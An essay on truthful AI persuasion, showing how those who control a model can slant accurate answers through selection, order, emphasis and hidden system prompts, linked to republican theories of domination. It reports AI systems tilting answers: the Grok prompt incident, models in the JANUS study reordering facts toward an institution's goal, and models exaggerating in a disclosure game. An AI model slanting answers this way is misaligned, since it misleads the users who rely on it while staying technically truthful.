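# Truthful AI Persuasion and Domination by Those Who Control the Model

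## How AI models persuade and where the worry comes from

In truthful AI persuasion, an AI model changes what people believe or prefer by giving them reasons, evidence or arguments, and tells them nothing false. Candidates, newspapers and neighbours also persuade people with reasons, evidence and arguments, as an ordinary part of democratic life. Persuasion by AI models is treated as a separate subject because millions of people now ask the same few systems questions in private, and a handful of companies decide how those systems answer.

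Suppose a country is debating a yearly tax on large fortunes, and several million citizens ask the same AI assistant whether the tax is a good idea. The company that owns the assistant wants the tax to fail and has set it to lead with the difficulties. The assistant replies that valuing private companies every year is expensive, that several European countries have repealed such a tax, and that some rich people have moved abroad to avoid one. It doesn't mention that wealth is spread much less evenly than income or that the tax would fall on very few households, though it will confirm both points to anyone who asks. Everything it says is true, so a fact-checker could read every transcript and find nothing to correct. Yet the conversations all emphasize the case against the tax, and a new owner could reverse that emphasis next week.

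The company here is a controller, meaning any person or body able to set what a model will argue, stress or refuse to say. It is also the supplier, the company that builds the model and offers it to others, though different parties can hold the two roles. Its assistant engages in accurate persuasion, in which every factual statement is true whether or not the selection is balanced. It does this through selective disclosure, which means choosing which true statements to make and which to leave out. Across many answers, this produces slant, a consistent tilt towards one side in what the answers include, stress or omit.

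### How a model comes to give the answer it gives

A conversational model is a statistical system with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, developers adjust these parameters until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The model learns grammar and facts this way, and also what the writers tended to emphasize. If most published writing about wealth taxes concerns the cost of collecting them, the model's answers will tend to emphasize cost too. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early analysis of persuasion by AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose answer to a question about cold weather and climate was that global warming is a hoax. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted that answer. Developers can choose which texts to include, filter out or repeat, but this is a blunt and expensive way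 to steer a model, since nobody writes an opinion on taxes directly into the parameters.

Post-training, the training that follows this general stage, shapes how the model behaves. In one common form, human raters follow written instructions to compare two answers to the same question, and developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer. Burtell and Woodside reported that such training took GPT-4 from about 29% to about 59% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The same method would work just as well if the instructions told raters to prefer answers that open with economic costs, and a test of truthfulness would not detect the difference. If the supplier publishes the trained parameters, making the model open-weight, outsiders with enough computing power can do their own post-training and become controllers themselves.

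The system prompt comes next. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation and that the user usually does not see. The supplier writes one for its own app, and a business that builds a product on the supplier's model can write another. The instructions are in ordinary language, and someone can add a line in minutes. In the wealth-tax case, "When asked about taxes, begin with the effects on investment" would be enough. In May 2025, an altered prompt led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unasked.

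Many assistants also search the web and write their answers from what they find. The supplier decides how the search works and which sites it favours or blocks. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers to voters' questions on seven platforms. The answers carried 1,571,181 citations, about ten each, and accuracy differed substantially between platforms. In tests reported in *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (States United Democracy Center), ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

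Retrieval also gives some influence to whoever publishes the most. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot could list the sitting senator's positions on immigration. It had little on the challenger, who had less detailed material online, and it declined to guess. This was careful and honest, but it still left Johnson with much more information about the senator than about the challenger.

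The last layer is memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations when it answers a new question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) measured how memory affects political answers. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Each user's account received the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers used memory.

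Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely the ratings spread). This effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but how the effect arose matters more here than its size. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers saw no substantial difference in sources or tone. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Memory pulled users towards the side they already favoured, unlike the imagined company in the wealth-tax case, which pulls everyone towards its own side. But a system that can fit its emphasis to each listener could be used for either purpose.

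Users can switch memory off, although the model often still has access to their full name and rough location. They have no comparable switch for the other layers. A business that builds on someone else's model can typically write a system prompt and choose some of the sources, while the supplier has access to every layer. Outsiders have trouble telling which layer produced a given answer. Johnson recalled that ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics at all. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, while stating that it shouldn't tell him how to vote. Nothing in the conversation showed who had changed this behavior or whether the change was intentional. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases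 might shape the answers.

### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from about 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). The survey asked whether people were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, which excluded other kinds of AI, other elections and past use. The high figure comes from two civic organisations, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compared the two figures and attributed the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

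Other surveys bear this out. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) had a broader question, about using chatbots to learn about politics, and 56% of adults answered "never". That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. The answer options matter too. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes as of August 2026, up from 9% in 2025. Another 20% did so "rarely", and counting them raises the figure to 35%. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put a yes-or-no question about news to chatbot users in February, and those who said yes made up only 13% of all adults. Growth between February and August cannot explain the gap between 13% and 35%, because a quarter of adults had already chosen "rarely" or more in 2025. Many people who do something rarely will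 probably say no when asked if they do it.

The low figure is the better guide to the strongest kind of influence. Of Pew's 8%, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, which is still several million people. 63% of Americans told Verasight that they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide on a candidate in the midterms. But some voters who spoke to NPR relied on chatbots for minor races, where thin news coverage leaves little else to check an answer against.

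People also see AI-written text without asking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Most searches have nothing to do with politics, so this figure measures a search company's potential reach rather than how many voters it does reach. Chatbot use is also concentrated. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini, and fewer used any other chatbot.

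### Where the worry comes from

Burtell and Woodside set out the worry in 2023, when there was little experimental evidence (researchers have since measured how far conversations with models shift political opinions). Their definition of AI persuasion is broader than the one above. It covers any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, intentionally or not, so a video recommender could count. They argued that machines might become better persuaders than people because a model can draft many replies and pick the one most likely to work, does not tire, costs little to run, and can use all its earlier conversations to adjust its message. They also gave reasons for doubt. A model has no body language or first-hand experience, and people may distrust a machine if they distrust the company or government that owns it.

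They warned that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs would become highly correlated with the machines' output. Those beliefs might then depend even more strongly on "a very small group of humans administrating the systems", or drift towards whatever suited the machines' own incentives.

The remedies they discussed only partly address this warning. One was to require AI systems to be truthful, which they thought promising against some of the worst problems. In its narrow form, though, truthfulness only means not stating falsehoods, and the wealth-tax assistant already meets that standard. Another was to restrict powerful persuasive systems to a few governments or corporations thought to be responsible. That could keep the technology away from fraudsters and propagandists, but it would do so by officially giving control to the very small group the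 warning was about.

In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna later gave a version of the worry that does not depend on AI being unusually persuasive. McKenna took AI to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts and saw the main danger as a few powerful actors coming to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public questions. That could happen even if every argument in the stock were good.

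AI persuasion raises two other related questions. The first is about falsehood. Models get things wrong, and Haner reported that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. A model might also lie by stating something it doesn't believe. Burtell and Woodside call a system "truthful" when its statements match reality and "honest" when they match its own beliefs. The wealth-tax assistant could be both. Better fact-checking would make models more reliable, but it wouldn't change what the assistant's owner chose to emphasize.

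The other question is whether AI systems might pursue aims of their own, against the wishes of the people who built them. Researchers call the difficulty of preventing this the alignment problem. In the wealth-tax case, the model does exactly what its controller wants, so solving the alignment problem would, if anything, make it easier for a controller to get the slant it asked for.

The remaining question is about power between people. Republican political theory (unrelated to the US party) defines freedom as not living at another's mercy. In this tradition, people are dominated if someone has the power to interfere with them at will and with impunity, even if that power is never used. Suppose a controller can decide which true considerations millions of citizens hear first on a political question, can change its mind whenever it likes, and answers to nobody who could stop it. Does it dominate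 those citizens, even if it deceives no one and has so far chosen to be fair?

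## What a persuader can do without saying anything false

People who ask for an honest answer usually want more than one that contains no false statements. They may have any of four standards in mind, and an answer can meet some of them but not others.

### Four standards for an answer

An answer is accurate if every factual statement in it is true. It is not misleading if a reasonable listener can rely on it without forming a false impression. It is balanced if it treats the considerations on each side comparably. It serves the listener if the speaker chooses what to include based on what the listener needs rather than what the speaker wants the listener to conclude.

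The wealth-tax assistant's answer is accurate but fails the other three standards. Someone who asks whether a tax is a good idea and hears only drawbacks will probably think there is little to say in its favor, which is false. The answer also covers only one side, which the company chose because it wants the tax to fail.

With small changes to the case, an answer can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a student preparing for a debate asks for the strongest arguments against the tax, and the assistant gives exactly the same points. The answer is still one-sided, but it doesn't mislead the student, who knows it gives only one side and needs that side for the debate.

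Suppose the company responds to criticism by ordering the model to give three points for and three against on every question. The answers become balanced, but balance can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) describes an experiment on climate change by Sander van der Linden and collaborators. Participants who saw a petition disputing human-caused climate change, signed by 31,000 supposed scientists, lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus. When participants also saw that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, the two messages cancelled out, leaving them no better informed about how far the experts agree.

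Finally, suppose someone asks for help with a pension, and the assistant adds a paragraph about the wealth tax because the company wants to keep the subject in people's minds. The paragraph is accurate, balanced and not misleading, but it is there for the company's purposes.

It can be hard for an outsider to judge whether an answer serves the listener. The philosopher Claudia Mills imagined a politician who talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood without mentioning support for gay rights. The politician announces that support at a rally with a gay and lesbian group, but saves a plan to cut AIDS research for a rally with Citizens Against the Deficit. Mills thought this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event and it makes sense to focus on what an audience cares about. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the first audience may care about gay rights as much as jobs,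 and that the politician avoids the subject because it would lose votes. A reporter could attend all three events and compare what was said, which is harder to do when an AI assistant talks to each citizen alone.

### When persuasion counts as rational

Philosophers often treat rational persuasion as the harmless kind of influence, in contrast to manipulation and coercion. Mitchell and Douglas define it in four clauses. One party, A, rationally persuades another, B, to take up an attitude if:

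- (i) A gets B to take up the attitude;
- (ii) A uses no means other than giving B reasons for it;
- (iii) B takes it up because B recognises at least some of those reasons; and
- (iv) A intends all of this to happen.

Clause (i) makes persuasion a matter of success, so an argument that moves nobody is only an attempt.

Clause (ii) rules out hypnosis, threats and bribes. A threat gives someone a reason to act, but it creates that reason rather than pointing out an existing one. Lies also fail this clause, because Mitchell and Douglas count something as a reason only if it is a fact that favours the attitude. Telling someone that a glass of poison is water gives them no reason to drink it. Mitchell and Douglas also count only reasons that the persuader states explicitly. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, finds this too narrow, since a film of a factory farm with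 hardly any narration seems to give viewers reasons to object to factory farming. The disagreement matters less for a chatbot that answers in words.

Clause (iii) excludes lucky accidents. Suppose you call a friend to argue that her old phone is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices during the call that the sound is poor and decides to buy a new phone. You changed her mind by talking to her, but your reasons played no part in it.

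Clause (iv) excludes people who change minds without meaning to. Mitchell and Douglas hold that someone who tries to persuade a group intends to persuade each member, including those the speaker has never heard of. A company that writes one system prompt for several million users would count as trying to persuade every one of them. Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software could itself be a persuader, but this doesn't matter in the wealth-tax case because the company has the intention.

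The four clauses are meant to be sufficient rather than necessary. Influence that satisfies them should count as rational persuasion even for people with strict views about what qualifies, and other kinds of influence might count too.

The wealth-tax assistant seems to satisfy all four, since the cost of valuing private companies is a real reason against the tax. Some worse cases seem to satisfy them too. Mitchell and Douglas imagine Daphne, who knows that the corner shop is closed and wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles reasons sensibly from it to the false conclusion that the shop is open. A climate sceptic who publishes only genuine evidence, but picks it from one side,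 also qualifies. Mitchell and Douglas don't deny that such cases are rational persuasion. They conclude that rational persuasion can wrong the listener.

McKenna adds that a plain, factual manner can hide this kind of selection. A historian who claims to set out the facts without spin may present only a few of them, chosen to flatter a favourite figure. Chatbots mostly write in the same plain, factual manner.

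### What accuracy leaves open

A controller who never allows a false statement still has at least six things to decide:

- Selection, or which true statements go in. The assistant can mention the countries that repealed a wealth tax and leave out those that kept one.
- Order. The drawbacks can come first, where a hurried reader will see them.
- Emphasis. The rich people who moved abroad can get a paragraph, and the revenue half a sentence.
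- Volume. The assistant can produce a dozen objections in seconds, or repeat one objection in every conversation that touches on tax.
- Topics. It can bring up the tax when someone asks about housing, and never bring up inequality.
- Refusals. It can draft a letter opposing the tax, then reply to a request for a supporting letter that it doesn't take sides.

A fact-checker has nothing to examine in a refusal or an omission. Order and emphasis leave more evidence, and they are also harder to reconcile with clause (ii). If a reader turns against the tax partly because the drawbacks came first, something other than reasons influenced them. Selecting which reasons to present does not conflict with the clause, because the persuader still gives only reasons, so even a strict definition of rational persuasion allows it.

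Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested what language models do with this freedom when given a goal. They built 160 scenarios in which an institution, such as a bank or an employer, explains a decision to someone affected by it. Each scenario included three facts for the decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the six facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once under a system prompt that assigned a role and stated what the institution wanted, but not how to achieve it.

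Even with a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But all twelve configurations moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones, by about 11 percentage points on average, and the shift was statistically significant in eleven. The wording also tilted towards the goal in all twelve, according to another language model that checked for changes such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Seven significantly changed how much space they gave each side. Larger models and models that reason before answering were not consistently more neutral. Legal scenarios produced almost no distortion in most models, while media, workplace and finance scenarios produced the most.

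A check for false or missing facts would have caught very little of this. But Giannouris and colleagues supplied six short facts and asked for a summary, so including all six was easy, and the result doesn't show that models resist leaving things out. An open question about a wealth tax has hundreds of relevant facts, and the model has to omit most of them whatever its instructions. A controller can also order an omission. The scores describe the text, so they don't measure how far the changes would move a reader's opinion.

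### How a truthful sender can double its support

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a persuader can gain from selection even when listeners correct for it. Bayesian listeners update their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. The paper's example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers work for a company and a citizen.

Suppose the company wants people to support a tax break for investment. A citizen will support it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to work, and they start out thinking the chance is 30%. This is as if the tax break were one of 100 proposals that the citizen can't tell apart, of which 30 would work and 70 would not.

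The citizen backs none of the 100 proposals if they learn nothing more, and backs the 30 that work if they learn the full truth about each one. The company can win support for more than 30 by choosing what the citizen finds out. It looks for a test that every working proposal passes and that 3/7 of the others also pass. For instance, the assistant might report whether investment rose in the year after a pilot scheme began. Investment always rises where the tax break works, but it sometimes also rises where the tax break fails, because the wider economy is growing.

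All 30 working proposals produce the favourable report, and so do 3/7 × 70 = 30 of the others. That makes 60 favourable reports, half of them about proposals that work. A citizen who hears one should therefore believe:

P(works | favourable report) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough to win the citizen's support. The other 40 proposals get an unfavourable report, and the citizen correctly rejects them. Using only true reports, the company has won support 60% of the time instead of 30%.

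No test could win support for more proposals. The citizen backs proposals only when at least half of those with the same report work, and only 30 work, so at most 60 can win support. Full information would make the citizen certain, which is more than the company needs, since 50% confidence is enough. The company instead gets 30 useless proposals backed by giving them the same report as the 30 good ones.

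The assistant's reports don't make the citizen's decisions any more accurate. A citizen who rejects every proposal without asking the assistant decides correctly 70 times out of 100. One who follows the reports also gets 70 right, by correctly backing 30 proposals and rejecting 40. With full information, the citizen would get all 100 right.

The result depends on the citizen having a threshold. The citizen's average belief must stay at 30%, and it does because 60% of the reports lead to a belief of 50% and 40% lead to a belief of zero. If support rose in strict proportion to belief, the company would therefore gain nothing on average from designing the test. A vote has a threshold because the voter must pick a side, whereas an opinion on a 0–100 scale may move more smoothly. If the citizen had started at 50% or more, the company would already have their support and would do best to reveal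 nothing.

The most important assumption is that the citizen knows the disclosure rule, which in the example means knowing which test the company chose and how often useless proposals pass it. Kamenica (2019), in a later review of the field, made the same assumption. The company doubles its support even though the citizen knows it designed the test for this purpose, so publishing the rule would not remove the company's advantage.

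A citizen who doesn't know the rule may take "investment rose" as proof that the tax break works. They would then back every proposal that gets this report, even if more than half of those proposals are useless. The company could look for an encouraging true fact about each of the 100 proposals and might win support for all of them. The 60% ceiling applies only when the citizen is well informed.

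Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the company and the citizen start with the same 30% estimate, that the citizen calculates correctly, and that no competing persuader supplies other information. Real questions are more complicated than a choice between "works" and "doesn't work". In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post applying the idea to AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

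The basic version also assumes that the company cannot hide a test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the company can withhold results, provided that listeners can verify whatever it discloses and know which test it chose. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) similarly finds that, under general conditions, a sender who gathers information privately and cannot make binding promises in advance can do as well as one who can.

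### When silence counts against the speaker

Two papers from 1981, however, suggest that buyers can infer the truth when a seller withholds information but cannot lie. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but can be vague or say nothing. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". A buyer can work out that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume that it is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague, and reveals the true number.

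The argument holds even without competition. Grossman was mainly interested in a monopolist whose customers would never deal with it again. This seller has the strongest motive to mislead, but he found that even it would disclose everything. If this carried over to AI, a single dominant assistant couldn't mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. A citizen who heard nothing about how many households would pay the wealth tax would infer that the number was small, so the company would lose nothing by stating the number.

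Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal but not misreport any of them. Buyers suspect that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so he discloses everything. Milgrom states that this requires buyers to be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something, which amounts to being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."

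Milgrom then changed one assumption by limiting how many facts the buyer can take in, and full disclosure no longer occurred. Suppose the salesman has a hundred facts and the buyer can take in only five. There is now an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by acting differently) where the salesman always reports the five most favourable. The buyer knows that these are the best five and that the other 95 are no better than the weakest of them. But even a suspicious buyer can't work out what those 95 facts are.

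People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers tended to withhold more. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. A person who asks an assistant about a tax rarely gets feedback on which facts the answer left out.

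### Which case an AI assistant resembles

Users can hold an assistant's silence against it only if they know which side the controller favours and what the assistant could have told them. Users of a general-purpose assistant usually know neither. They may not suspect that it has a side, and they often ask because they don't know the relevant facts. Silence is also ambiguous because the assistant's knowledge has gaps. And an answer of a few paragraphs can hold only a few considerations, so the user is like Milgrom's buyer with room for five facts.

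The resemblance to Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader is closer but imperfect. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, object that an AI adviser speaks after seeing the question and the facts, and cannot bind itself to a disclosure rule that outsiders have verified. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) argues that advance commitment also fits poorly with open-ended conversation, and proposes that the persuader explain its disclosure rule during the conversation. Without an outside check, though, the listener would have to take that explanation on trust.

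The objection is sound for a model in a single conversation, but a controller acts before any conversation begins. It writes the system prompt and chooses the search settings once, and these apply to millions of answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a rating agency that decides in advance how it will score hospitals. Choosing search settings is especially close to what their prosecutor does in deciding which witnesses to call. If the controller limits the assistant's searches to sites that oppose the wealth tax, the assistant can truthfully say that it found little in favour. The usual inference from silence fails here because the assistant isn't holding anything back.

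Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include medical trials, whose designs researchers must register publicly before enrolling anyone. But a citizen does not know the rule an assistant follows when its system prompt is hidden. The assistant therefore avoids both the suspicion that defeats Grossman's seller and the 60% limit on a persuader whose methods are known.

The strategy in such a case would probably come from the controller rather than the model. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play a game in which the model sees a number between 0 and 1 and benefits if the listener's guess is too high by a set amount. In theory, the model should reveal only a range. The models mostly announced the number plus the set amount, a crude exaggeration that an informed listener can subtract. When the researchers added a hint about how many ranges to use, the reasoning models gave a theoretically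 correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. Some models can therefore be strategically vague, but in this abstract game they did so only when given a hint.

Users have a defence that Grossman's buyers lacked. They can ask for the best case on the other side, which takes no special knowledge. People who routinely ask this will undo much of the selection, unless the controller also has the assistant refuse or give a feeble reply. A refusal is risky for the controller, because a user who gets help with only one side then has some evidence of slant. A feeble reply is safer, since the user would need to know the strong arguments already to notice that they were missing.

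## What domination means

Even if the company in the wealth-tax case ordered fair answers tomorrow, it could tilt them again next week. Whether its users would then have a complaint depends on what freedom requires. Republican theorists base their answer on a much older case.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. By this standard, freedom as non-interference, a slave is largely free if his master has a legal right to whip him but never does, and lets him work, marry and travel as he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* draws out two stranger consequences: this slave is freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and he becomes freer still as he gets better at reading his master's moods and pleasing him.

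Republicans reject these conclusions because the slave can act only with his master's permission. For them, freedom is non-domination, which the slave lacks however well his master treats him. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, including doors you don't want to go through. If only the door you prefer had to be open, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them all open, whether you get through still depends on him.

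Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him never to return it without 24 hours' notice. If she asks for the key at midnight and Bob refuses, he interferes with her, but on her own terms. Republican theorists hope that a state can relate to its citizens in roughly this way.

### Pettit's definition

Philip Pettit, who has done more than anyone to develop this view, published its best-known definition in 1996, in an article that later appeared in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (Pettit, 2010). One party dominates another to the extent that it has:

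- a capacity to interfere;
- with impunity and at will;
- in certain choices open to the other party.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition of interference as "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". Physical restraint, threats and manipulation count as interference, but accidents, bribes and rewards do not. For Pettit, manipulation includes controlling the agenda and shaping people's beliefs by deceptive or irrational means. Whether giving someone true reasons could ever count is a harder question. Interference need not be wrong. Someone who deliberately occupies the only phone box to stop you making a call interferes with you even if they have every right to be there. An omission can also be interference. A pharmacist who refuses, without good reason, to sell an urgently needed medicine leaves the patient with worse choices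 than patients can normally expect.

On Pettit's account, someone dominates you only if their capacity to interfere with you is ready for use. A crowd that would have to organise itself before it could overpower you does not yet have that capacity, so Pettit calls this virtual rather than actual domination.

Someone interferes with impunity if they face no penalty and don't have to justify themselves to anyone, and at will if they can start whenever they like. Few people today have such power in full, so domination comes in degrees. It can also be limited in scope, as when an employer dominates a worker only on the job. Such a worker is dominated even if they agreed to the arrangement, and Pettit suggests that this is why republicans refused to accept contracts of slavery.

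Usually everyone involved knows who has power over whom, and this knowledge produces fear and flattery. Pettit allows one exception, which is that people may be dominated without knowing it when someone can secretly manipulate their options or expectations.

A master's good character does little to reduce domination. In 1996 Pettit held that a master with harmless inclinations dominates as fully as any other, but that a master dominates somewhat less if he accepts a code of honour and others can rebuke him for breaking it. Pettit later became stricter. In a 2012 passage quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), he accepts only "external checks" that remove the option of interfering, replace it or make it unthinkable. Sincerely believing that interference would be wrong is not enough, because people sometimes act against their beliefs.

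### Three accounts of arbitrary power

Republicans often shorten "with impunity and at will" to "arbitrary". They don't mean random, since a slave who can predict his master perfectly is still a slave. But they disagree about what makes power arbitrary, and their answers fall into three groups:

- On the interests account, power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. Pettit's early work contains versions of this idea.
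- On the rules account, it is arbitrary unless effective and publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, defends this procedural view against Pettit.
- On the control account, it is arbitrary unless the people subject to it share control over it. This is Pettit's later view, and he now prefers the word "uncontrolled".

A simple example shows how they differ. A woman owns every house in a remote valley, and her tenants can't afford to move away. Here are four ways of deciding who has to leave.

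| Who decides on evictions | Interests account | Rules account | Control account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, for any reason, though she has never evicted anyone | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| A judge, strictly applying published rules that the owner wrote in her own favour and can no longer change | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| A manager, whose decisions outside inspectors overturn whenever they harm the tenants, by standards the inspectors keep secret | Not arbitrary | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
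| An assembly where every tenant has an equal vote and can propose any eviction | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Not arbitrary, if no group always loses |

The kind owner fails all three tests, so the accounts agree about the kind master too. They come apart over the remedy.

The rules account explains why written rules help even when they are unfair. A tenant who knows exactly what would get her evicted doesn't have to laugh at the owner's jokes. Lovett's example is a privileged group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he accepted the uncomfortable implication that even a regime like apartheid might cease to dominate if it strictly followed explicit rules, although it would remain oppressive. The obvious objection is that somebody wrote the rules. Pettit argues that when a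 judge has no discretion in applying a discriminatory law, it is the legislature that dominates. In the valley, nobody can change the rules any longer, but the rules still weaken the tenants' position against the owner.

The difficulty with the interests account is defining people's interests. If their interests are whatever they say they are, a sufficiently propagandised population would not count as dominated. If their interests are what is really good for them, a theory of freedom becomes a theory of the common good, and a tenant who disagrees with the inspectors will still feel that someone else is running her life. If the inspectors had published their standard, they would not count as dominating under the rules account either, because Lovett counts publicly known goals as constraints.

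Under the control account, the tenants get a say in resolving this disagreement. But a single voter in a large population controls almost nothing, and a tenant who loses the vote has to leave anyway. Pettit answers that nobody can demand more than an equal share of control, since a larger share would mean dominating the others. Critics reply that an equal or fair share of control may still not amount to control. If the same three families in the valley lose every vote, their equal votes give them little protection. The assembly's voting procedure is publicly known, which counts in its favor under the rules account, but it sets no limit on what the majority may decide.

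Sources disagree about how far Pettit changed his mind. The *Republicanism* entry treats "uncontrolled" as a clearer word for what he always meant, while the *Domination* entry traces a shift away from his earlier emphasis on interests. The choice between the three accounts of domination matters more than this history, because a published rulebook, a benevolent regulator and a vote would each satisfy only one of them.

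### Private and public domination

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties (*dominium*) and domination by the state (*imperium*). Husbands with legal powers over their wives and employers who can dismiss workers at will are examples of the first. A state can reduce private domination by punishing assault, allowing divorce and protecting unions. But a state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to dominate its citizens, so republicans have to guard against both kinds.

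Pettit has a rough test for each danger. People pass the "eyeball test" if they can look others in the eye without reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This test allows inequality, as long as differences in wealth and influence don't leave some people at the mercy of others. For the state, Pettit uses the "tough-luck test". Every law disappoints somebody, and citizens pass this test if those who lose can put a decision down to bad luck rather than to a will hostile or indifferent to them. He thinks this requires equally shared control over government, including ways to challenge its decisions.

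Domination of a person also differs from domination of a people. Suppose an empire gives the people of a colony no political rights but rarely passes laws for them. Individual colonists may go years without any official troubling them, yet the empire could change every law they live under, and as a people they could do nothing about it. Joseph Priestley made this complaint about Britain's rule over its American colonies in 1769, arguing that the power to make the colonists pay one penny was also the power to make them pay their last. If the colony wins independence and its new government taxes more heavily, the people have less freedom as non-interference, but republicans would say they have become freer.

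The two kinds can also occur separately. A fully self-governing people may still let husbands dominate wives. Conversely, Hamilton argues that technology executives can use their platforms' algorithms to influence a country's elections from abroad, without answering to its citizens. If so, a private company, like a foreign state, could weaken a people's control over its government even if it never threatened any citizen individually.

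### Whether only the probability of interference matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that domination is bad for freedom because it makes interference more likely, and that republicans have therefore given a new name to something familiar. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Carter argues that dominated people are less free even when nobody interferes with them, because they are always more likely to suffer constraints, other things being equal. People who define freedom as non-interference can therefore condemn slavery without a new concept of freedom.

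This works well for ordinary masters, since most of them did interfere. The disagreement is about masters who are unlikely to. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each year that the kind master will interfere with his slave, and a one in a hundred chance that a thief will rob a free citizen in the nearest town. If only these probabilities count, the slave is better off than the citizen. Republicans reply that the slave still has a master. The *Republicanism* entry describes their aim as making him less of a master, rather than a better person.

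Pettit also points to flattery. If the slave flatters a bad-tempered master every morning, interference becomes less likely, but it seems wrong to say that he has flattered his way to freedom. Carter and Kramer can reply that the need to flatter is itself a loss of freedom, because they measure freedom by the combinations of things a person can do, and the slave can't both speak his mind and escape the whip.

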